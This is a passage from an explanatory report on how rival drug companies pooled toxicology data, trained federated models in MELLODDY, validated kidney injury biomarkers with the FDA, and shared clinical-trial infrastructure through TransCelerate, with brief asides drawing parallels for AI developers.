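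The pooled data could answer the question about rats that no company could answer alone. Of 1,854 compounds in four-week rat studies, 965 (52%) affected the liver and 870 (47%) the kidneys. One member found that other companies had already worked on the same biological target for more than 15% of the compounds in the database. If a company's new drug damages rats' kidneys and rivals' drugs for the same target did too, the target is probably the cause, and a different molecule won't help. If the rivals' drugs didn't, the chemists can try changing the molecule. They can also check whether compounds that share a suspicious fragment of its structure injure the liver more often than the rest.

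Another analysis of the database supported an existing safety limit of 1 mg a day over a lifetime for impurities that do not cause mutations. It also suggested that patients could tolerate more in short trials. Sanz and colleagues report that companies used the database in their daily work and sometimes avoided new animal studies by comparing their compounds with competitors'. However, many of Sanz's co-authors worked for consortium members, and the paper gives no figures for the drugs or animals saved.

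The prediction models are harder to judge. In 2014 the project had 74 models, all of which its scientists had built without the companies' reports. Toxicologists had written those reports to support decisions about single drugs, and they choose doses differently for each one, so an injury at a high dose of one compound is hard to compare with an injury at a low dose of another. Comparable studies also ran out quickly. An early attempt to compare the highest harmless dose in two-week and four-week studies relied on 28 studies from one company. (It suggested that doubling the length of treatment roughly halves the harmless dose.)

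The project ended with nearly 200 models, but only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals, which was the original purpose. Most of the others predicted simpler things, such as whether a compound affects a particular protein or how the body absorbs it. Each prediction came with an estimate of its reliability, but Sanz and colleagues give no overall figure for accuracy. The database is therefore the better-documented success. A consortium that promises its funders a prediction system should expect to spend most of its time getting and cleaning data.

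When the grant ended, the small firms in the project took over the software as a commercial product, with a board of users to oversee them. Sarntivijai and colleagues explain that upkeep is difficult because a database is worth keeping only if its value to the remaining users exceeds the cost of maintenance, and it loses value quickly if nobody adds to it.

### Adding patients: eTRANSAFE

Results from animal tests are much more useful when they can be checked against what happened to people. eTRANSAFE set out to do this between 2017 and February 2023, again with 13 companies and with Lhasa as broker for the animal data. It cost €40 million, half of it public money, according to Biotech Spain's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project to share data*. The partners linked 12 databases, which included 6,500 studies from eTOX, public records of clinical trials, the FDA's reports of side effects,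 and companies' safety reports on drugs already on sale. They also had to match the terms used by animal pathologists to those used by doctors.

The companies gave data faster than they had to eTOX, partly because new studies were already in a standard electronic format. But halfway through the project, their lawyers had marked 91% of the donated data as unfit to share even with the other members. Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*, propose "partial data sharing" as a remedy. A company would release the whole animal study but remove the structure, the target, the disease and its own name. Members could still count how often an injury occurs in each species. If a rare injury turned up, they could ask the owner for more in confidence. (AI developers could strip reports of incidents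 in much the same way.)

Companies can also share only their data on untreated control rats, which was never very secret. Five companies began pooling this data to build "virtual control groups", which might one day replace some living control animals. The project had a working prototype by 2023, but regulators will want years of comparisons between virtual and real groups before they rely on the virtual ones.

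For dealing with lawyers more generally, Sarntivijai and colleagues advise a consortium to agree with senior managers at the start on one set of criteria for releasing data, so that nobody has to seek permission for each case. Bayer's general permission had shown that this was possible inside one company.

By the end of the project, eTRANSAFE held almost 10,000 animal studies with results for individual animals, whereas eTOX had only group averages. In *eTRANSAFE*, Sanz, Pognan and colleagues use the project's link to patient data to compare skin damage from four cancer drugs in animals and people. Two of the drugs caused severe injuries such as ulcers in both rats and patients, while monkeys were much less sensitive. This suggests that monkeys are not always a better model for humans than rats. The comparison covered only four drugs, but an earlier analysis of a wider range pointed the same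 way.

According to eTRANSAFE, the software company Instem took over the platform and launched it in March 2023 as a subscription product called Centrus. A university in Barcelona keeps the project's data and code for former members to use in research, and many of the tools are open source. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, published in 2025, continues the idea of building models together. It grew out of discussions in eTRANSAFE about how companies could pool the data they use to train their own models.

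### Training together without moving the data: MELLODDY

If lawyers won't release most of the data even to a broker's other clients, the companies can keep their data in-house and share only what a model learns from it. MELLODDY tried this from June 2019 to May 2022. Its budget was €18.4 million, including €10 million from the drug companies, according to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*.

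The data came from laboratory tests of how chemicals act on proteins and cells rather than from animal studies. The ten companies had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds. Companies guard such results closely because patents do not yet protect most of the compounds. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even revealing which compounds are similar between two companies would disclose too much.

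Their method, federated learning, trains one model on data in several places. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Every company converts its data into the same format with the same software and removes the names of its tests.
2. Every company receives an identical copy of the shared part of the model, which turns a chemical structure into a set of numbers. It adds a private part, which turns those numbers into predictions for its own tests.
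3. Each company's computers compare the predictions with its real results and work out how to adjust both parts to reduce the errors.
4. The company keeps the adjustments to its private part and sends those to the shared part, in disguise, to a central server.
5. The server adds up the ten sets of adjustments and returns the total. Every company updates its copy, and the process starts again from step 3.

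In mathematical terms, the companies jointly minimise

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*L*₁₀,

where each *L* is the model's error on one company's data and each *w* is the weight that company gets. MELLODDY normally gave every measurement equal weight, so companies with more data had more influence.

The disguise in step 4 matters a great deal. An attacker who intercepted one company's adjustments could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular compound. Each pair of companies therefore agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the true adjustments of companies A, B and C are 4, 1 and −2, and their secret numbers are 7 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. The server receives:

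- from A, 4 + 7 + 5 = 16
- from B, 1 − 7 + 2 = −4
- from C, −2 − 5 − 2 = −9

The sum is 3, the same as 4 + 1 − 2, but none of the three messages reveals a true adjustment. The real system also added a number that all the companies knew but the server didn't, so the server couldn't read the total either.

A member could still learn from the total that some company had tested a certain compound, but not which one. That protection fails if one company leaves, because the others can compare the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. They also assume that members may be curious about one another's secrets but will follow the procedure honestly. An outside security firm audited the platform, and at least three drug companies had to approve any later change to its code.

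Secrecy makes free-riding harder to detect, since nobody can see how much each company's data helped. A standard measure of this, the Shapley value, averages what a company adds to every possible combination of the others. Calculating it for ten companies would mean training 1,023 models, one for each combination. The third year's training already cost $1.2 million in computing.

### How much the ten companies gained

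All ten companies got better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical improvement of 4% in sorting active compounds from inactive ones and 2% in estimating the strength of an effect. Each percentage is the share of the gap to a perfect score that joint training closed. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from September 2026, the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at sorting. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a sorting score of 0.7 to about 0.712. Closing 2% would raise a score of 0.35 for estimating strength to 0.363.

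That is a small improvement for three years of work, and the review calls the gains modest. The models could make confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules (12% in the review), which may matter more to a company starting on unfamiliar chemistry. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main scientific report, found markedly larger gains for safety tests and for tests of how the body handles a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

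Lhasa has tried a simpler method that needs far less communication. Each company trains a model on its own data and uses it to label about 350,000 public chemical structures as active or inactive. The broker combines the labels and trains a new model on them, so no company's structures or model updates leave its premises. Lhasa Limited's *Effiris QSAR 2021* (2023) reports a trial in which eight companies predicted whether compounds block hERG. This protein helps to control the heartbeat. The combined models did better than any single company's model. However, Lhasa was describing its own product, and hERG blocking is much easier to predict than organ damage.

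Neither method would replace a database like eTOX. A toxicologist who finds a strange kidney injury wants to know which other compounds caused it, at what dose and in which animals. A federated model can only predict whether a new compound will have an effect that the companies already test for. Companies that want both searchable records and predictions could pool the records they can clear for sharing and use federated learning for the rest.

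Drug companies have kept using federated learning. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train those models on their data. Five companies are trying it for antibodies and similar drugs in a pilot called FAITE, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (April 2026). Their laboratories use different tests, conditions and formats, so the companies have to agree on how to record their data even if they never show it to each other.

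## Validating safety tests together: the kidney injury biomarkers

A database such as eTOX can show which compounds have damaged rats' kidneys, but a doctor running a trial needs to know whether a new drug is damaging a volunteer's kidneys. C-Path launched the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in 2006 to validate tests that could detect such damage. Its work on kidney injury is the best-documented case of rival companies validating a safety test together. Regulators accepted the first tests for use in rats after about two years. Acceptance for use in people took another ten years and was much narrower.

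### Why the standard blood tests react late

For decades, drug companies have had to report two blood tests of kidney function to the FDA and its European counterpart. One measures creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and the other measures urea nitrogen, which comes from breaking down protein. Healthy kidneys remove both from the blood, so the levels rise when the kidneys filter less.

But kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, so a drug can kill many cells before filtering slows enough to show in the blood. If creatinine settles at twice its normal level, the kidneys have already lost about half their filtering capacity. Creatinine may also change little in the first day or two after an injury. It depends on muscle mass too, and urea nitrogen rises when a person is dehydrated or eats a lot of protein.

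This matters less in an animal study, because a pathologist can look at the kidneys under a microscope afterwards. Doctors can rarely do that with a volunteer. The HIV drug efavirenz killed kidney cells in rats but not in monkeys or people, and researchers traced the damage to a toxic by-product specific to rats. Companies routinely abandon drugs when they can't find such an explanation, although only 40–60% of harmful findings in animals predict harm in human trials, according to the National Academies' *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009).

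### Seven markers, three laboratories

Many companies had developed newer tests for their own use. According to C-Path, regulators did not accept them because each company used different methods and nobody independent had checked the results. The consortium set up working groups by organ to address this. By 2015 it had 18 member companies, and its groups covered the kidney, liver, heart, skeletal muscle, blood vessels and testis, according to Sauer and colleagues.

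The kidney group considered 22 markers and decided that it had enough evidence for seven, all of which can be measured in urine. Merck and Novartis had done most of the work. They identified the markers, tested them in rats and then shared their findings with the other members, as Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* explains. An FDA laboratory added studies of one marker. Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009), in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*, the FDA's assessment of the project, describe what each laboratory did:

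| | Novartis | Merck | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rat strain** | Han Wistar | Mostly Sprague Dawley | Sprague Dawley |
| **Substances that harm the kidneys** | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| **Substances that don't** | 2 | 9 | None |
| **New markers measured** | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor 3 | KIM-1 |

KIM-1 (kidney injury molecule-1) is a protein that damaged cells in the kidney's tubules make in large amounts and shed into the urine. The tubules are tiny tubes that reabsorb useful substances from the filtered fluid. Albumin is a normal blood protein that ends up in the urine when the kidney's filters leak or the tubules fail to reabsorb it.

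The rats received a substance for 3 to 22 days, usually at several doses. Pathologists then examined a slice of kidney and graded the damage from 0 (none) to 5 (massive). The companies judged both the new markers and the old blood tests against this grade. Merck and Novartis also agreed on a common vocabulary for the damage.

All three laboratories studied the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin, but KIM-1 was the only new marker they had in common. Even for KIM-1, Merck and Novartis never split a urine sample so that both could measure it. The other companies contributed mainly by examining the evidence and supporting the application. *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare and Goodsaid, 2010), a joint account by the consortium and its regulators, has co-authors from at least eleven other drug companies, including Pfizer, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline.

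### How to score a test

A test's sensitivity is the share of injured animals that it flags. Its specificity is the share of uninjured animals that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a laboratory measures a marker in nine rats and expresses each result as a multiple of the normal level:

- five uninjured rats: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1
- four injured rats: 1.1, 2.5, 4.0 and 9.0

If the laboratory sets the alarm threshold at 2.0, the test flags three of the four injured rats and one of the five uninjured ones, so its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 80%. At a threshold of 1.05, the test flags all four injured rats but also two of the uninjured ones, so specificity falls to 60%.

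A company could make its marker look good by choosing a convenient alarm level. Researchers avoid this by drawing an ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible level. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. The nine rats make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the injured rat has the higher reading in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90.

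### How much better the new markers were

Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues (2010), in *Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury*, compared KIM-1 with the old tests, using injuries to the tubules. They set each test's alarm so that it would wrongly flag only 5% of uninjured rats:

| | KIM-1 | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novartis: sensitivity, all injuries** | 79% | 52% | 44% |
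| **Novartis: sensitivity, mildest injuries** | 71% | 48% | 29% |
| **Novartis: AUC** | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| **Merck: sensitivity, all injuries** | 99% | 71% | 68% |
| **Merck: sensitivity, mildest injuries** | 99% | 45% | 20% |
| **Merck: AUC** | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The gap is widest for mild injuries, where an early warning is most useful. In Merck's gentamicin study, KIM-1 in rats on the highest dose had reached 23 times its normal level by the third day, when their creatinine was still normal. Their creatinine was clearly raised by the ninth day. Creatinine also gave a false alarm in a Novartis study, where a liver poison raised it in rats with undamaged kidneys.

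These figures come from people with an interest in the result. Many worked for Merck or Novartis, and others had discovered KIM-1. Merck's figures for the mildest injuries also depend on only 20 injured rats. But two companies using different strains of rat both found a clear advantage, with nearly identical alarm levels of 1.87 and 1.88 times normal.

KIM-1 also misses or understates some injuries. It missed mild injuries in 14 rats given furosemide, a drug that increases urination, perhaps because furosemide damages a different stretch of the tubule. In an FDA experiment with mercury, the highest dose caused the worst possible damage, yet KIM-1 rose less than creatinine. One explanation is that dying cells can no longer make the protein. A company that relied on KIM-1 alone might therefore underestimate a very severe injury, which is a good reason to keep using the old tests alongside it.

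### What the companies and the FDA argued about

The consortium sent its first submission in June 2007 and eight supplements by the end of November, mostly to answer questions from regulators. One dispute was about rats that had received a toxic drug but showed no damage under the microscope. The consortium preferred to leave these rats out, arguing that if a marker rose in one of them, it might have detected an injury too early or too small for the pathologist to see. The FDA's reviewers wanted to count such rises as false alarms, because nobody had shown that damage would have followed.

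In the example with nine rats, suppose the uninjured rat with a reading of 2.1 had received the drug. Leaving it out raises the specificity at an alarm level of 2.0 from 80% to 100%, and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.94. The effect was smaller in the real data from the Novartis studies, where counting every animal lowered KIM-1's AUC from 0.91 to 0.88 and creatinine's from 0.73 to 0.72. KIM-1 still performed much better than creatinine. The FDA had the better argument, since we should not assume a new test is right whenever it disagrees with the reference.

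The other dispute was about the reference. Most of the pathologists knew what dose each rat had received, and someone who expects damage is more likely to see it. People who grade an AI model's answers can be biased in the same way if they know which model wrote them. The FDA proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. The consortium instead sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI International, the research institute that had helped plan C-Path.

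This second reading was an imperfect check. The pathologist used a different grading scale, and Novartis had not relabelled its slides at random, so he might have been able to guess the doses. In 42% of cases, he and Novartis disagreed about whether a rat was injured at all. Of the 57 rats that Novartis had graded as undamaged, he found at least slight damage in 53. With his grades, KIM-1's AUC on the Novartis slides fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. KIM-1 still outperformed creatinine, but on the Merck slides albumin no longer clearly outperformed the old tests.

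The FDA was reviewing a submission that included data from its own laboratory, and critics of such partnerships worry about this kind of closeness. In this case the reviewers don't seem to have gone easy on the consortium. They rejected its preferred statistics, asked for the second reading and published the unflattering results.

### What the regulators accepted in 2008

The FDA replied on 14 April 2008 with its *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, which allows companies to use all seven markers to look for sudden kidney injury in rats, as long as they still run the old blood tests and examine the tissue. The letter recommends KIM-1, albumin, clusterin and trefoil factor 3 for damage to the tubules, and the other three mainly for damage to the filters. It does not allow routine use in people, but a company can negotiate that with the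 agency for a particular drug.

The European Medicines Agency accepted the markers too. This was its first joint qualification of biomarkers with the FDA, according to PharmaTimes' *EMEA, FDA jointly qualify renal biomarkers* (2008). The two agencies received one application and discussed it jointly with the consortium, but each made its own decision. Japan's regulator later qualified the same markers.

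Blank and colleagues explain why the FDA went no further. No harmless substance had been tested in all three laboratories, and Merck had not measured KIM-1 in any of its nine studies of substances that don't damage the kidneys. Vaidya and colleagues later reported that KIM-1 stayed normal in Merck's rats after they were given a liver poison or a heart poison. The pathologists had examined only one thin slice of one kidney from each rat. Many doses were so high that the damage was already extensive. There was also little evidence about whether the markers fall again as the kidney heals, which a doctor would need to know before giving a volunteer a drug that might injure the kidneys.

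Animal researchers seem to have widely adopted the markers. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of another consortium that worked on kidney markers, describes such tests as routine across the industry but gives no figures.

### From rats to healthy volunteers

Validating a kidney marker is much harder in people than in animals, because researchers can't remove people's kidneys to check for damage. The most practical reference is creatinine, the test the new markers are supposed to beat. If a marker rises while a patient's creatinine stays normal, the marker may have caught an injury that creatinine missed, or it may have given a false alarm, and nobody can tell which without a tissue sample. According to Sauer and colleagues, the consortium works around this by using animal studies to link the marker to visible damage, and then human studies to show how it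 behaves in people.

In July 2015 the consortium and the FNIH Biomarkers Consortium asked the FDA to qualify a combined score of six urine markers. KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C came from the rat project, and the other three were osteopontin, NAG and NGAL. The FDA qualified the score in October 2018. It was the first safety biomarker the agency had qualified for use in human trials, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018).

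The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* sets out the calculation. The laboratory first divides each marker by the amount of creatinine in the same urine sample, to correct for how diluted the urine is. It then divides the result by the volunteer's own level before taking the drug. This gives six ratios, *F*₁ to *F*₆, and the volunteer's score is their geometric mean:

score = sixth root of (*F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₆).

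If three markers don't change, two double and one quadruples, the score is the sixth root of 16, or about 1.59. The researchers take the geometric mean of all the volunteers' scores and compare it with a table of expected values for healthy groups of that size. A result above the chosen threshold means the group's markers don't look like those of healthy people who have taken no drug.

A group score can hide one person's injury. If all six markers quadruple in one of six volunteers and stay the same in the other five, the group's score is only 1.26. The FDA therefore asks researchers to investigate any very high reading in a single volunteer, although it did not qualify the score for monitoring individuals.

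The evidence came from two small studies. In the first, 89 healthy people gave urine samples without taking any drug, and 76 of them gave enough for the analysis. The second followed 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. All had surgery and 35 also received cisplatin, which injured the kidneys of 13 of them.

The score should have been higher in those 13 patients than in the rest. *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* (Blank and Thompson, 2016) reports that it did not differ substantially among the injured patients, the uninjured ones and those who had surgery alone. The cancer patients were already outside the healthy range before treatment. Nobody had checked the thresholds on a second group of healthy people, and blood in the urine could interfere with some of the laboratory tests.

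The two reviewers, who had also worked on the rat markers, still recommended a limited qualification. The score would supplement the standard tests, so it would add little risk for volunteers. Animal studies and published research suggested that the individual markers were useful. The consortia also hoped that a limited qualification would encourage companies to collect more data, which could support a broader one later. This is a sensible way to get a new test into use, but the 2018 decision is weak evidence that the score can detect kidney injury in people. Blank and Thompson wanted the score to indicate only that a group differed from normal and needed further investigation.

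The restriction to groups also makes sense because few healthy volunteers suffer kidney injuries. *Acute Kidney Injury Biomarkers in Perioperative Care*, a review of research on patients, reports that KIM-1 has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 84%. If two of 100 volunteers had injured kidneys, a test that accurate would probably detect one or both injuries, but it would also flag about 16 of the 98 others. The test may be more accurate in healthy volunteers, since sick patients have many other reasons for abnormal results.

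### The attempt to widen the use since 2018

The two consortia now want the FDA to qualify a panel of eight markers for people with normal kidney function. The panel adds albumin and total protein to the earlier six. Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer helped pay for the work, according to C-Path's *FDA Accepts Qualification Plan for Urine Biomarker Panel*.

The FDA accepted the plan on 6 December 2024. In its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), the agency again asked, as it had at the previous stage, whether the laboratory tests for the six newer markers were reliable enough for decisions about one person. It also wanted evidence that the tests work across the full range of levels likely to occur in the trial. The consortia planned to send the complete evidence in mid-2025, but C-Path still lists it as something the FDA has invited them to submit.

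The main human results appeared in January 2025 in *Urinary Kidney Injury Biomarker Profiles in Healthy Individuals* (2025). Researchers collected three urine samples over four weeks from healthy volunteers. They also tested mesothelioma patients before surgery and cisplatin treatment, three times in the first 12 hours afterwards, and then daily for six days. Six of the eight markers did better than the standard tests, according to ReachMD's *Six Novel Biomarkers May Improve Early Detection of Kidney Injury* (2025). First author Sushrut Waikar, who advises three drug companies on kidney markers, said the markers could reveal damage within 24 hours (C-Path's *New Biomarkers Could Improve Early Detection, Monitoring of Kidney Injury* (2025)).

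These results are more encouraging than the 2018 results, and the timing of the samples suits a marker that rises within hours. But the evidence still comes from healthy people and from patients with one cancer who had major surgery and received the same toxic drug, so it can't show how well the markers would detect milder injuries from other drugs.

Some companies already use the 2018 score. Pfizer had a drug that injured rats' kidney tubules, and tested it in a Phase 1 trial with 12 healthy volunteers. The FDA qualified the score for this situation. *Qualified kidney injury biomarkers demonstrate value during early clinical drug development* reports that the score was about 30% higher at a dose of 100 mg than with a placebo, which Pfizer took as evidence of kidney injury.

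In November 2025 five scientists from Genentech, Merck and C-Path published a paper on similar cases from several companies. They found that the markers had influenced decisions about doses and whether to continue with a drug. C-Path (2026) reports that more registered trials have named the markers in advance as safety measures since 2018, but does not say how many. All five authors of the 2025 paper belong to the consortium, and companies have little reason to publish cases in which the markers misled them. The paper is therefore better evidence that companies use the markers than that the markers improve their decisions.

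### Qualification step by step

The FDA's present procedure has three stages, which *Extracellular RNAs as potential biomarkers for cancer* summarises. (The 2018 score went through an older version.)

1. **Letter of intent.** The applicant describes the marker, how to measure it, what problem it would solve and how companies would use it.
2. **Qualification plan.** The applicant sets out the evidence it has, the studies it still needs and how it will analyse them.
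3. **Full qualification package.** The applicant submits all the data and analyses, and the FDA decides.

The FDA has to accept each stage before the applicant can move to the next. After qualification, companies can use the marker for the stated purpose without proving again that it works.

The stated purpose is the context of use. Sauer and colleagues compare it to the label of a medicine, which says who should take it and for what. The 2018 context of use contains these restrictions:

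- Researchers must use the score alongside the standard kidney tests.
- It is for Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, which rules out trials in patients.
- It covers injury to the tubules, so it may not reveal damage to the filters.
- There must already be a reason to suspect that the drug harms the tubules.

A narrow context of use needs less evidence because there are fewer ways for the test to go wrong, but it also makes the test useful to fewer companies. The best choice for an applicant is a narrow use in which the existing test clearly fails. The consortium did this with a liver marker called GLDH. The usual liver tests measure enzymes that muscles also contain, so they can falsely indicate liver damage in people with muscular dystrophy. Muscles contain very little GLDH. The FDA has qualified GLDH for clinical trials, including those in patients with muscle disease.

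The kidney applications repeatedly ran into trouble over laboratory methods. In 2009 the FDA's reviewers complained that the consortium had supplied too little evidence that its measurements were reliable. Blank and Thompson made a similar complaint in 2016, and the agency was still asking for more evidence in 2024. Scientists naturally care more about whether a marker reflects an injury than about whether a test kit gives the same result twice. A consortium could save years by sending identical samples to several laboratories at the start, which Merck and Novartis never did.

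Reused data also caused delays. The companies had designed their rat studies to learn about drugs rather than markers. The mesothelioma trial was meant to find the highest safe dose of a treatment, and its doctors did not collect urine at consistent times. Members can contribute such data cheaply, but the consortium often can't use it to answer the regulator's questions. It then has to pay for a dedicated study, and some projects stop there. In November 2019, the consortium sent the FDA a letter of intent for four muscle injury markers. The FDA accepted it, but C-Path lists no completed plan.

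A Letter of Support is quicker to obtain than qualification. *FDA backs further study of kidney biomarkers* (BioCentury, 2014) describes the first such letter, for osteopontin and NGAL, which came four years before both became part of the qualified score. But early endorsement carries a risk. The European agency issued a letter for liver markers in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019 because of misconduct at one of the research centres involved, according to *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol*. Independent results from a second laboratory might have exposed the problem sooner.

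### Why a qualified test may go unused

Qualification allows companies to use a test but doesn't require them to. The kidney score doesn't replace any existing measurements, so a company that adopts it pays for six more on top of the old ones. The FDA notes that manufacturers sold the kits for all six markers for research use only. Samples for three of the markers needed an extra step to remove salt, and it was unclear what to do if one of a volunteer's six results was missing. C-Path (2019) published a user's guide to help with such problems.

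A company may also be afraid of what it will find. Technology Networks reported that when the FDA accepted the rat markers, it made their use voluntary but required companies to submit any results they collected. Suppose a company's drug passes the standard tests, but KIM-1 rises slightly. The company has to explain the rise to the FDA, and may need another study to show that it was harmless. It could have avoided this by not measuring KIM-1. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid the better test, especially if they suspect their drug harms the kidneys.

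The incentive is different for a company whose drug has already injured animals' kidneys. Without a sensitive marker of kidney injury, the FDA may keep the dose in people too low for the drug to work, so having one could save the project. This probably explains why the published cases involve drugs that were already under suspicion.

The FDA's old habits may also slow adoption. Its *Standard Safety Tables and Figures Kidney Injury Targeted Analysis Guide*, which helps reviewers investigate possible kidney injuries, includes charts of creatinine and filtering capacity. A company that wants to present KIM-1 results has to design its own charts, without knowing whether the reviewer will be able to read them. Adding the qualified markers to such guides would take the FDA very little effort and would make companies more confident that reviewers will use the results.

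## Sharing trial infrastructure: TransCelerate

A new kidney marker is of little use to a drug company until the FDA accepts it. But drug companies also duplicate much work that they could simplify without a regulator's permission, such as training the doctors who run their trials. Ten of them founded TransCelerate BioPharma in September 2012 to reduce this duplication. RAPS's *Major Pharmaceutical Companies Join Together to Address Regulatory Challenges* (2012) lists five American founders (Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly, Abbott and Bristol-Myers Squibb) and five European ones (Roche, Sanofi, GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca and Boehringer Ingelheim).

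### Who pays and who decides

TransCelerate is a non-profit, but US tax law classes it as a business league, like a chamber of commerce, so it can't sign the kind of partnership agreement with the FDA that C-Path has. ProPublica's *Transcelerate Biopharma Inc*, which collects its tax filings, shows revenue of $38.6 million and expenses of $31.7 million in 2024. TransCelerate received no donations or grants, and nearly all the money seems to have come from members' fees. According to TransCelerate's 2025 annual report, *The Power of Forward*, its members spend more than $130 billion a year on research and development, so they pay TransCelerate about three cents for every $100 they spend on research.

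Members also have to lend staff. TransCelerate's 2013 accounts included about $10 million of income, and a similar amount of expenses, that did not count for tax purposes. This was probably the value of the time members' employees donated.

TransCelerate had only two employees of its own in 2013 and 25 in 2020, according to Siviq's copy of its filings, *Transcelerate Biopharma Inc*. Consultants do much of the organising. In 2020 TransCelerate spent $8.9 million on outside project managers, more than its $7.6 million payroll. It also spent $2.5 million on lawyers, mostly from the firm Kilpatrick Townsend, and charged four-fifths of that to its projects rather than to general management. Much of the legal work was probably on agreements that let members exchange drugs and data. A similar body would likely have to pay for lawyers throughout its life.

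The largest companies have the most control. These were the rules in 2020:

| Type of member | Annual research budget | Votes per company | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Over $2.5 billion | 3 | 10 for charter members, up to 4 for others |
| **Tier 2** | $100 million to $2.5 billion | 1 | Up to 6 |
| **Associate** | Under $100 million | None, except to fill their own seat | 1 |

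The chief executive had the remaining seat. The charter members, the large companies that joined by the end of 2012, each appointed a director, while the other companies had to elect theirs. If 14 large companies and six smaller ones voted together, the large ones would have 42 votes and the smaller ones six.

Small firms can fairly object that they have little say in tools that may become standard across the industry. In 2020 TransCelerate had no associate members, so their seat was empty. Its current membership rules bar associates' staff from the board and the main committees. TransCelerate does set fees by research budget, and it doesn't require associates to lend staff. Siviq shows that it also lowered the Tier 2 threshold early on, from $500 million to $100 million, which gave more mid-sized companies a vote. Small firms can download many of the tools for free without joining, but they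 can't decide what goes into them.

### What the companies stopped doing separately

A trial's sponsor is the company that pays for it, and its sites are the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients. Much of the duplication affected the sites, because each sponsor had its own procedures.

| Project | What each company did before | What members share now |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Made doctors take its own course on the rules for running trials | A minimum standard for courses, so members can accept one another's certificates |
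| **Site portal** | Ran its own website for sites, with its own password | One website for trials by different sponsors |
| **Monitoring** | Sent staff to check most trial data against patients' records | A method for concentrating on the riskiest sites and most important data |
| **Protocols** | Wrote trial plans in its own format | A common template |
| **Comparators** | Bought rivals' drugs through wholesalers | A network for buying them from the manufacturer |
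| **Control-group data** | Kept the results in its own archive | A database of patients who received a placebo or standard treatment |

Suppose a doctor runs trials for six companies that each require the same four-hour course. She spends 24 hours on the training, or four if the companies accept one another's certificates. The companies give up nothing of commercial value by accepting them.

A shared portal is harder to get right because it saves work only if most of a site's sponsors use it. A site with six sponsors has six passwords. If three sponsors move to the shared portal, the site needs four. If only one moves, the site still needs six and has to learn a new system. If every company that moved also kept its old portal running for trials already under way, the site would need seven, one more than it had before the shared portal.

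Companies monitoring a trial need to know how many problems are normal. They now set limits in advance, for example on the share of patients who drop out, and investigate if a trial exceeds them. But a company may have run too few trials to know where to set the limits. *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials* describes how members pooled their records. Each removed the names of its trials and sent the data to an independent consultant, who adjusted the totals so that no company dominated them. Without this adjustment, if one company contributed 80 trials with a 20% dropout rate and four others contributed five trials each with a 10% rate, the average would be 18%. That figure would mislead the other four and come close to revealing the large company's own rate.

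No independent figures seem to exist for the savings from the training, portal and monitoring projects. TransCelerate reports more than 600 tools and 700 "benefits realized" on its website, but the second number means little without a definition of a benefit.

### From common templates to digital protocols

A protocol sets out who can join a trial, what treatment they receive and what the doctors measure. The common template supplies standard wording for some passages and suggested wording for others. This helps sites and ethics committees find the same information in the same place, whichever company wrote the protocol. Outsiders use the template too, and the MRCT Center (2022), an academic centre for clinical trials in Boston, published its own annotated version.

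Free distribution is less of a problem here than with a safety test. If a company outside TransCelerate uses the template, sites become more familiar with it, which also helps the members. TransCelerate reports over 500,000 downloads across all its tools, from more than 100 countries. But a download doesn't show that anybody used the tool, and one company may download the same tool many times.

Members are now converting protocols into a form that computers can read. Staff often copy the schedule of visits and tests from the protocol into several other systems, which a digital protocol could fill in automatically. By September 2025, most members had told TransCelerate that they were "making progress" on the conversion. Applied Clinical Trials' *TransCelerate Highlights Digital Momentum and Global Collaboration in 2025 Annual Report* (2026) called this "majority adoption", which is a stronger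 claim, because a company that has started a pilot is making progress but may still write almost all its protocols the old way.

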